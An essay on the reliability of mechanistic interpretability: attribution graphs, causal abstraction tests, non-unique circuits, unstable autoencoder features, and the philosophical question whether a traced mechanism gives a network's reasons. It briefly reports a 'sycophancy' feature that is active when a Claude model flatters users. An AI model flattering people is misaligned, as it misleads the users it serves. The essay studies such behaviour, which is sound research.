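Error nodes mark the gaps in an attribution graph. A wrong account is harder to spot, because it can be complete and still describe steps that the network doesn't take. For example, the theory that a thermostat runs on a timer has no gaps. Only a test that changes the temperature at the thermostat, such as putting it on a sunny wall, would show that the theory is wrong. Anyone who judges a network by its algorithm therefore needs to know whether the researchers' tests could have ruled out the alternatives.

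### Same outputs, other workings

Suppose a layer computes its output from a number a, and another number, b, equals a in every text in a transcoder's training data. A transcoder that uses b instead of a will reproduce the layer's output on those texts without error. Researchers who study the transcoder will conclude that b matters, even though the layer doesn't use it. They will find the mistake only if they come across a text where a and b differ, or if they change b and see that the layer's output stays the same.

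Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement model could produce the same outputs through a different mechanism. Its transcoder is trained on a wide range of text to reproduce the MLP output at every layer, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing the final answer. They hope this makes a different mechanism less likely, but they say they cannot guarantee it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Findings from the mouse apply to the patient only if the two are alike in the relevant way.

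More than one account may fit the evidence about the Copenhagen features. In graphs built with single-layer transcoders, these features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders don't show this reinforcement, but it may also happen in the model.

A good imitation of each layer doesn't guarantee a good imitation of the whole model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, transcoders reproduced MLP outputs more accurately than one of the neuron-based alternatives. But when the substitutes ran as complete models, the transcoder version's predictions differed more from the original model's than any neuron-based version's did.

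Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on a behavior that researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 small tends to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. The Goodfire team trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and found features that are active just before large numbers in a sequence, which seems right for the task. However, the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributes only if the war began between 1706 and 1714.

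The neurons look like parts of a general comparison, while these features look more like fixed preferences and special cases. Some of the difference may arise because the Goodfire team chose its features using a single prompt and the earlier study used many. Still, someone who had seen only one account would have a different idea of how GPT-2 compares years than someone who had seen only the other.

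### How well do the graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically. For pairs of features, they calculated from the graph how much the earlier feature influences the later one, then switched off the earlier feature in the original model and measured the effect on the later one. The predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The graphs are therefore a good but imperfect guide to which connections matter most.

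For a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects one layer later. The cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for effects in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. A value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. For example, if the change shifted two activations in the original by 1 and 0, it might shift them by 0.8 and 0.6 in the replacement. The squared error would then be 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Both figures are what one would expect if the effects in the replacement were about the right size but pointed in a somewhat wrong direction.

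The discrepancies compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the effects gets gradually less accurate, and their predicted size can be badly wrong, possibly because the local model keeps the network's rescaling factors fixed. Larger dictionaries didn't improve the predicted direction, and there were signs that they made it slightly worse. Since larger dictionaries also leave less of the model's activity unexplained, a more complete account may not be more faithful.

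The interventions in the case studies are a coarse test of the graphs. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try a range of layers, and use the layer where the effect is largest. A graph implies how much each feature should affect each later one, but two graphs that differ on those effects could both pass this test.

### Swapping a value between two runs

In a stricter approach, researchers propose an algorithm and check whether the network responds to internal changes as the algorithm would. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description in which changing an intermediate value has the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the algorithm's output as the prediction. Researchers copy the activity thought to hold an intermediate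 value from one run of the network into another, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs match.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives four items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. With letters in place of the paper's lists of numbers, the answer for A A B C is "no," because A matches A but B doesn't match C.

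One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose researchers think they have found the activity that stores the result for the first pair. They run the network on D E F F, where the first pair doesn't match, and paste that activity into the run on A A B C. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes." If it does, the result is impressive, because the network answers "no" to both of the original inputs.

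But perhaps the activity only stores the first letter. Pasting it would then turn A A B C into D A B C, where neither pair matches, and the answer would also be "yes." The researchers need a different swap to tell the two accounts apart.

| Input that supplies the pasted activity | Answer if it stores whether the first pair matches | Answer if it stores the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| D E F F | yes | yes |
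| D D F G | no | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. Even a score of 100% favors that algorithm over another only if the other would have scored lower.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Nobody can list every possible account of a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

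Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that the two inputs are not both on. Another checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. The two algorithms give the same answers but take different intermediate steps, so a researcher might reasonably ask which one the network uses.

The team ran two searches. In the first, they tested every combination of the network's parts, kept the circuits that still gave the right answer for every input, and looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate values in every interchange intervention. Neither search produced a unique answer.

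| What might have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit that computes XOR | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | An average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Perfect matches for both candidates |
| The location of a given algorithm | Several locations for each, with 159 perfect mappings in total |

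Researchers can interpret the same neuron in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both its inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will say that the neuron detects when at least one input is on, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say that it detects when both are on. Both descriptions are accurate for every input, but they lead to different accounts of the algorithm.

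The 85 circuits have 45,543 interpretations between them. The team also found multiple interpretations in other networks when it repeated the search with different starting weights, sizes and logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because the search skipped many large circuits.

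This may not carry over to language models. An account of XOR has to fit only four combinations of inputs, which is an easy test. Fewer accounts also fit networks trained on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But the team found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

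There is now some evidence from language models too. A Goodfire essay reported that removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar." Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change takes. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model and tested all 4,096 combinations of them, replacing their activations with ones from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba, in this case). Replacing all 12 changed the model's preferred answer on 28 of 32 questions across three models. On 17 of those 28, either of two combinations with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident in its answer. A researcher who found only one of these combinations might have presented it as the mechanism.

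Yavuz also found a case where the standard evidence pointed to the wrong conclusion, that 12 neurons carry information about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer on questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did nothing. But swapping in the 12 neurons' activations from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely differ from one question to the next. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, like the neuron whose activation always stays close to 5.

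### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

An intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers have to find it before they can swap it. They often do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables between runs and convert the result back into activations. A linear map amounts to a rotation (or reflection), so each new variable corresponds to a direction in the original space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways.

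Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for swaps between real inputs. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any possible output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. It can recover the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select activations that make the network give this answer.

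In one set of experiments, linear maps matched the two-pair algorithm to the early layers of a trained network but did much worse in the third layer. Complicated maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. They also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

With language models, complicated maps achieved perfect scores on interchange interventions for a version of the Mary and John task, even when the models' weights were random. These models don't identify the right name, so no account of how they do so can be correct. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the proposed algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

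The theorem's limits suggest how to make the test more meaningful. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that a map trained on some examples will work on others. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names scored low on different names. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the language model had finished training, so their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps on this basis, though the preference seems sensible.

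### Would another dictionary have different features?

Attribution graphs avoid the worst of this problem because their features correspond to directions. But they have a related problem, because those directions depend on how the dictionary was trained. If training the dictionary again would have produced different features, an account based on them may depend as much on the dictionary as on the model.

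Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with the closest feature in the other and counted it as shared if the two directions were similar enough. Only 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the small model Pythia 160M, and only 30% between those with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even after nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't show that a feature would appear again in another run.

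An older type of autoencoder, which penalizes total activation, gave more consistent features than TopK, a popular newer type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features. Larger dictionaries were less consistent than smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

The differences may be less serious than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate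 for their lower activity. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things like punctuation or fragments of words.

Although the unstable features differed individually across runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Two surveyors could similarly describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other using northeast and northwest. If unstable features are like this, a researcher should not rely much on any one of them, though the group may still describe something real in the model.

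A tougher check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. This can happen because a random network still receives real text and tends to respond in a similar way each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few words.

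In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one version, training could adjust each feature's direction only slightly from a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's output. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

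The same study also used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, so the researchers could check whether the autoencoders found the right ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while capturing 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK was the less consistent design across runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so consistency is evidently not the same as accuracy.

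These studies tested autoencoders, and transcoders might do better because they have to predict what a layer computes. But transcoders have a similar training objective, and researchers label their features the same way. The interventions on the Dallas prompt are better evidence than the labels because they changed the model's answer in the way the account predicted.

Even a reliable feature may be too narrow for the account it appears in. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Researchers call this feature splitting and usually deal with it by grouping features by hand, so a box labeled "say during" would partly reflect someone's decision about which features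 belong together. An account that fits one prompt may also fail on the next only because different members of the group are active.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The common practice of preferring the simplest account often fails to settle on one, because rival accounts can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, either 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, and both are wrong about the network, which uses A and B together.

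Switching off one part at a time shows which account is right. If X is 1 and researchers switch off A, the network still outputs 1 because B is still on. The circuit with only A would output 0, so this test rules it out. Switching off B rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves the account with both parts. This example shows why researchers should test an account in several ways. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy when they removed the name movers and backup heads took over. Preferring the simplest account would have led researchers to the wrong answer here. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful account.

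Simplicity is more effective as a restriction on the alignment map. If researchers allow only linear maps, they can no longer make every algorithm fit every network. But they may miss information the network stores in some other form, so they need a reason to think there is none. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding this case by case. A reasonable safeguard is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that network too, the fit is weak evidence about how the trained network works.

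Perhaps the best test of an account is to predict the result of an intervention or input that played no part in building it. Without such a test, the maps that failed on unfamiliar names would have looked perfect. Wang and colleagues, for example, predicted the mistakes their model makes on passages that repeat both names, which a model that ignored repetition would not be expected to make. But a successful prediction rules out only accounts that imply a different result, so researchers have to think of the rival accounts first.

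Different accounts of the same evidence are sometimes compatible. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities and give identical predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on how much detail it includes, and that a circuit is trivially an accurate interpretation of itself. A coarse account and a detailed one can both be true. Most of the XOR accounts can't be reconciled this way, because they have the same level of detail but assign different roles to the same neurons.

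### When the surviving accounts agree

Process knowledge doesn't require a unique account. If every account that has passed the tests implies that the network is suitable, a user can rely on the network without knowing which account is right. Anyone who needs XOR can accept any of the 85 circuits and either algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza both suit modular addition. By contrast, the two explanations of the scrambled malware request support different judgments about the same request in plain English, so a company can't rely on the refusal until it knows which explanation is true.

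Two recent studies of language models reach different conclusions about how often rival accounts differ in ways that matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a single automatic method to find 75 circuits for a simple copying task in five models. They varied how common the words in the prompts were and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. For this task, any one of the circuits would have led to much the same conclusion about what the model can do.

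*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method instead, to test whether two competent auditors would report the same thing about a model, as they might have to under the EU's AI Act. Mahale ran a circuit search on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings determined, for example, what replaces a removed part and how to score the result. About half of the combinations produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the model. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

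Some of this disagreement comes from circuits that nobody should accept. A third of the successful settings produced circuits with just 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right name only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in about 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the search results were not merely random. But the circuits differed in their answers as well as their labels. Even the larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time, tended to make their mistakes on different sentences. Two auditors with such circuits might therefore disagree about which sentences the model will get wrong, even if they agree that it is usually right.

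Mahale proposes a test that could also be applied to claims of process knowledge. An analyst lists the settings that a competent person could defend, derives a statement under each, and reports the share of settings that give the most common statement. An auditor who tolerates 20% disagreement would need that share to be at least 80%, and in Mahale's study it was 41.1%. The statements in that study concern location and size, which most users don't care about. The test would be more informative with a statement about fitness, such as "the model often names the wrong person when both names appear twice," because accounts that differ about the layers might well support the same statement about fitness.

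Accounts that agree may share a mistake if they all come from one method or the same kind of prompt. Agreement is more reassuring when methods with different weaknesses lead to the same conclusion about the same network. Analyses of transcoder features and of ordinary neurons both found the step from Dallas to Texas, but in two different models.

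## Is a mechanism a reason?

Even if researchers had a faithful, nearly complete account of how a network reached a conclusion, some people would still object that it doesn't answer their question. They want to know whether the network had good reasons, and they don't think a causal description can show that. Others reply that a supposed reason that isn't among the causes was made up afterward. Each side is right about something, partly because people use "process" to mean an algorithm when they talk about machines and acceptable principles when they talk about each other.

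### Why did the bank turn Lucie down?

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work on the philosophy of AI, mentions a system that classes someone called Lucie as high risk. Suppose Lucie has asked a bank for a loan, the bank's network gives her a high risk score, and the bank refuses. Researchers trace the score mainly to her postcode. When they change only the postcode in her application, the score drops far enough that she would have got the loan.

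Her postcode is therefore a cause of the refusal, but that doesn't make it anybody's reason. Suppose the decision is made by a loan officer instead of the network, and the officer is a football fan who dislikes the team from Lucie's area and marks down applicants from there without noticing. The postcode causes these refusals too, but it isn't the officer's reason for them. A second officer thinks "people from there often don't repay" and refuses Lucie on that ground. This officer has a motivating reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes roughly as a reason that a person takes to favor an action and that guides them in acting. A normative reason is one that favors the action in the judgment of a well-informed, impartial observer.

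Whether the cautious officer also has a normative reason depends on the borrowers. These invented figures show how many failed to repay.

| | Steady income | Irregular income | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie's postcode | 10 of 500 (2%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Elsewhere | 16 of 800 (2%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |

Borrowers from Lucie's postcode default almost twice as often as the others, but only because more of them have irregular incomes. Among people with steady incomes, 2% default wherever they live. If Lucie has a steady income, her postcode tells the bank nothing more about whether she will repay, and the cautious officer is refusing her for a bad reason. (A reason can also predict well and still be unacceptable. Many people would object to refusals by postcode if the postcode mostly indicated an applicant's ethnicity.)

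Now suppose that 6% of the people with steady incomes in Lucie's postcode defaulted. The network could process her application with exactly the same activations, but its high score would be better supported. A complete account of the network's steps fits both situations, so we can't tell from it whether the conclusion was warranted.

### Thermometers and knowledge

The classic argument that causes alone are not reasons comes from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which is about human knowledge. Sellars considers the idea that people know something is green if they reliably say "This is green" when looking at green things in standard conditions. The philosopher H. H. Price had criticized this sort of idea as the "thermometer view."

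Sellars accepts that reliability gives such a report some authority, since other people can infer from it that something green is there. But he argues that the report expresses knowledge only if the speaker recognizes this authority, which requires knowing that reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things. A thermometer is reliable, but it doesn't meet this condition because it can't recognize anything. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge means placing it in the "logical space of reasons," among things that people can justify, rather than describing it empirically.

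By this standard, the bank's network is like a thermometer. Its high scores may reliably indicate default, and the bank may be entitled to infer default from them. An attribution graph that leads from "postcode" to "high risk" is an empirical description, and adding more arrows won't make it a justification. *Making AI Intelligible* adds that Lucie can ask for a justification only if the system has said that she is high risk. It isn't obvious that storing a number in a database counts as saying anything.

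The best reply is that someone else can justify the network's output. People accept a thermometer's reading, even though the thermometer can't justify it, because a nurse can explain how it works and when to distrust it. A bank that knew its network's procedure could defend the scores in the same way, or find out that it couldn't. On this view the network still has no reasons of its own, but that may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to rely on it.

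Language models may also have a weak version of what the thermometer lacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about unfamiliar people, which works as a rough check on whether its answer is likely to be right. Sellars would hardly be satisfied, because the check depends on how famous the person is rather than on how reliable the model is.

### The reason somebody acted on

The opposing case also starts with human action. When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963 (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), many philosophers held that a reason explains an action by showing its point, and that this kind of explanation has nothing to do with cause and effect. Davidson agreed that reasons show the point of an action but argued that they must also cause it.

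On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind and believes that the action is of that kind. A driver who turns left at a fork to get to Katmandu wants to get there and believes that the left road leads there. The want and the belief make sense of the turn. However, people can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. The football fan may know that an applicant has an irregular income, a decent reason to refuse, yet refuse only because of the team. Davidson says that the difference lies in the word "because," and that the obvious way to understand it is causally. Anyone who understands it differently has to explain what else it means.

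The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal view of reason explanations the dominant one, though it has had serious opponents. If this view is right, causal evidence can show whether a stated reason was the actual reason for a decision, which justification alone cannot. Suppose the bank writes to Lucie that it refused her because of her short credit history, which might be a good ground. If researchers find that changing the credit history does not affect her score but changing the postcode lowers it, the letter has given the wrong reason. Researchers can test a language model's written reasons in a similar way.

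But Davidson's argument shows only that the reasons people act on are causes, not that causes are reasons. The football fan's dislike of a team was a cause, but it was never the fan's reason for refusing anyone. In 1963 Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for acting intentionally, and he later called that hope optimistic. He also came to hold that the reason with the strongest causal effect need not be the one the person considers best. Someone may order another drink while fully convinced that it is time to go home. So even if a feature is a reason, measuring how strongly it affects a network's output doesn't measure how good a reason it is.

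Philosophers of science give a different argument that a mechanism can answer a "why" question. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes. Their examples come from neurobiology and molecular biology, where people who ask why something happened often want an account of this kind. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) applies the idea to deep learning. Researchers break a network into parts and operations, work out which parts perform which operations, and can then combine what they learn into a model of the whole. In an image classifier, the mechanism starts with an input picture, continues through layers that detect edges and then more complex shapes, and ends with a probability for each class.

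Rabiza adopts a slogan from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, "explaining why by explaining how." The slogan is right about why the network gave Lucie a high score. But if Lucie asks why anyone should think she won't repay, an account of the network's layers doesn't answer her, because her question is about borrowers.

### What a label adds

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the network contains a "postcode" feature. Researchers chose that name, and a different name for the same activity could make the network look much better or worse.

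In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His reason explains the action only under some of them, because he wanted to turn on the light but had no wish to alert anybody. Similarly, the feature that responds to Lucie's postcode may respond to an area where many people default and where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The network seems prudent if we label the feature "high-default area" and bigoted if we label it "minority neighborhood," but switching the feature off has the same effect under either label.

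*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates two things that researchers call a feature. The vehicle is the internal activity, such as a direction in the activations, and the content is what the activity represents. An ablation shows that a vehicle matters, but not what it represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activity to represent a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent. Researchers can test the last condition by pasting the activity into a run on an input that lacks the property and checking whether the network treats the input as having it.

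Lucie's network could meet all three conditions for both "postcode" and "ethnicity" if the two nearly always go together. To separate them, researchers would have to compare members of the ethnic group who live outside Lucie's area with people from other groups who live in it. If the feature is active only on applicants from the area, "postcode" is the better label. The network might still produce unequal results for the ethnic group, but that finding would concern the network's effects rather than what the feature represents.

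Some labels also suggest a goal that the model may not have. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses a "sycophancy" feature in an earlier Claude model, which is active when the model flatters people. He points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The model may have an explicit goal of flattering the user, or the feature may only accompany flattering behavior. Someone who reads "sycophancy" in a diagram will probably assume the model has the goal, which the evidence doesn't establish.

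### Can a neuron count in favor of something?

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose describing a network's mechanism in terms of reasons, by computing how strongly each neuron supports a proposition. They start from a theory in which reasons to believe something add up as physical forces do. For example, black clouds and a weather forecast are each a reason to expect rain, and together they are a stronger reason.

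To apply this to a network, they take a sample of inputs, together with facts about each, and record a neuron's activation on every one. This list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition is the set of cases in which it is true. They begin with a probability for each case, usually the same for all, and multiply the probability of case k by e^(xₖ), where xₖ is the neuron's activation in that case. After rescaling, so that the probabilities again add up to 1, the cases in which the neuron is most active have become more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

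strength = ½ ln(odds of A afterward ÷ odds of A before)

In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, one neuron supports the proposition that the image shows a 3 with a strength of 2.36. A reason of that strength multiplies the odds by e^4.72, or about 112, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 93%.

The borrowers in the table can serve as a sample. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for applicants from Lucie's postcode and 0 for everyone else. Of the 2,000 borrowers, 124 defaulted and 1,876 did not, so the odds of default start at 0.066. The neuron changes them to

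(80e + 44) ÷ (920e + 956) ≈ 0.076

This gives a strength of about 0.07, so the neuron is a weak reason to expect default. Among borrowers with steady incomes, the odds of default are 1 to 49 both before and after, so the strength is zero.

The method can therefore show that the postcode is no reason to expect a borrower with a steady income to default, which a circuit diagram can't. It can show this because the sample includes facts about the world, and whether something is a good reason to believe a claim depends mostly on such evidence. But the network is the same in both calculations, so somebody has to know that borrowers with steady incomes are the right comparison for Lucie.

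The calculation also uses only the neuron's activations and the facts about each case. A neuron with the same activations but no connection to the output would get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the network acts on the supposed reason. Hornischer and Leitgeb test this separately with interventions. In the digit network, they reversed and amplified the activations of the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from recognizing the digit. Getting the network to name one particular digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

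They also tried the method on a small language model that had to say whether excerpts from movie reviews were positive or negative. They changed ten of the 896 numbers in its last layer, choosing those that counted most strongly for and against a positive review. The answer switched from "positive" to "negative" in 97.9% of the cases where it had been correct, and the reverse change worked in 98.6%. These are impressive figures for a method that takes little compute and needs no autoencoder. But the last layer is one step from the output, so its activity might represent that the review is positive, or it might just push the model toward positive words. The same kind of change also made the model write more positively or negatively about the film *Titanic*, which fits either reading.

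Their fairness test is closer to Lucie's case. They trained networks on census data from Alabama to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, and added a penalty if the output neuron supported a positive prediction more strongly for one sex than for the other. With a threshold of $25,000, the penalty reduced the difference and the network performed just as well. With a threshold of $50,000, there was no difference even without the penalty. However, the measure covers only the output neuron, so a network might score perfectly on it and still use occupation as a stand-in for sex.

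Sellars's objection applies to the whole approach. A thermostat's sensor reads higher in warm rooms, so by this definition a high reading is a reason to believe that the room is warm. It is a reason for the owner, who can draw a conclusion from it, but the calculation does not show that it is a reason for the thermostat.

### Beliefs, goals and concepts

If a network had reasons, they would presumably involve something like beliefs and goals. Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers have to look for these and not only for concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even a complete thought, such as that banks often deny loans to a certain group, can be either a belief or a goal.

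Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's main beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. In his example, the log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and a new goal of making that move. A more ambitious version would also record which of these states led to which others, and which mechanisms produced them. An entry for Lucie might be about as good a record of a motivating reason as one could want if it read: "Judgment: people from this postcode often default. Goal: avoid loans that won't be repaid."

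Existing methods supply pieces of such a log. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and could tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to indicate a white piece on a square that held a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Later researchers could read simple facts from a model, such as that Greg lives in Italy, by detecting when it had linked a name to a country. But researchers have to decide in advance which facts to look for, and they need examples with known answers. The methods work for states that resemble beliefs, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of facts in advance, but they mostly find concepts.

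Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behavior better than an explanation that cites its beliefs. But the algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, may miss patterns that hold across many algorithms, and, in his view, doesn't show why the system acted. Defenders of mechanisms can accept the first two objections but dispute the third, because for many purposes an account of what made the system act is an account of why it acted.

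A more basic objection is that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs to log. Chalmers avoids this by using a broader notion of belief, in which even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. That is a sensible way around an old dispute, but it also weakens the conclusion. If a thermostat has goals, then finding goals in a network isn't enough to show that it has principles or can recognize a good reason.

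Williams and colleagues recount that early studies trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and presented the results as the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the classifiers generalized poorly, and that information a model carries but never uses isn't a belief. Later researchers built better datasets and intervened on the activations to check whether they affected the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein now treat belief as a matter of degree.

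Davidson might have been among the skeptics. He thought that no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms, and that attributing beliefs and desires to people depends on a standard of rationality. On this view, nobody could write a table that converts activations into beliefs. Whoever filled in the log would have to judge, case by case, which beliefs made the best sense of the system. Chalmers hopes that a theory of what gives internal states their content will eventually determine which beliefs to attribute, but admits that nobody has a complete one.

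Even a perfect log would not show whether normative reasons support the network's conclusion. The entry about Lucie's postcode could accurately record what the network represents, and even be true of the area, without supporting the conclusion about her.

### When the procedure is enough

Much of this may not matter for a machine that does a defined job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that gives only predictions to an oracle. People can believe an oracle because it has usually been right, but not because of anything in the prophecy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks are better than oracles because each contains an explanation that researchers can extract, made up of the computations that lead from input to output.

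Whether such an explanation gives a reason to believe the output depends on the mechanism. In the network that adds on a circle, the trigonometry that explains the answer also justifies it. The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin match two facts that imply the answer, though they aren't a proof. When Claude wrongly credited Karpathy with a paper, his familiar name had suppressed the features for declining to answer, which explains Claude's answer but gives no reason to believe it.

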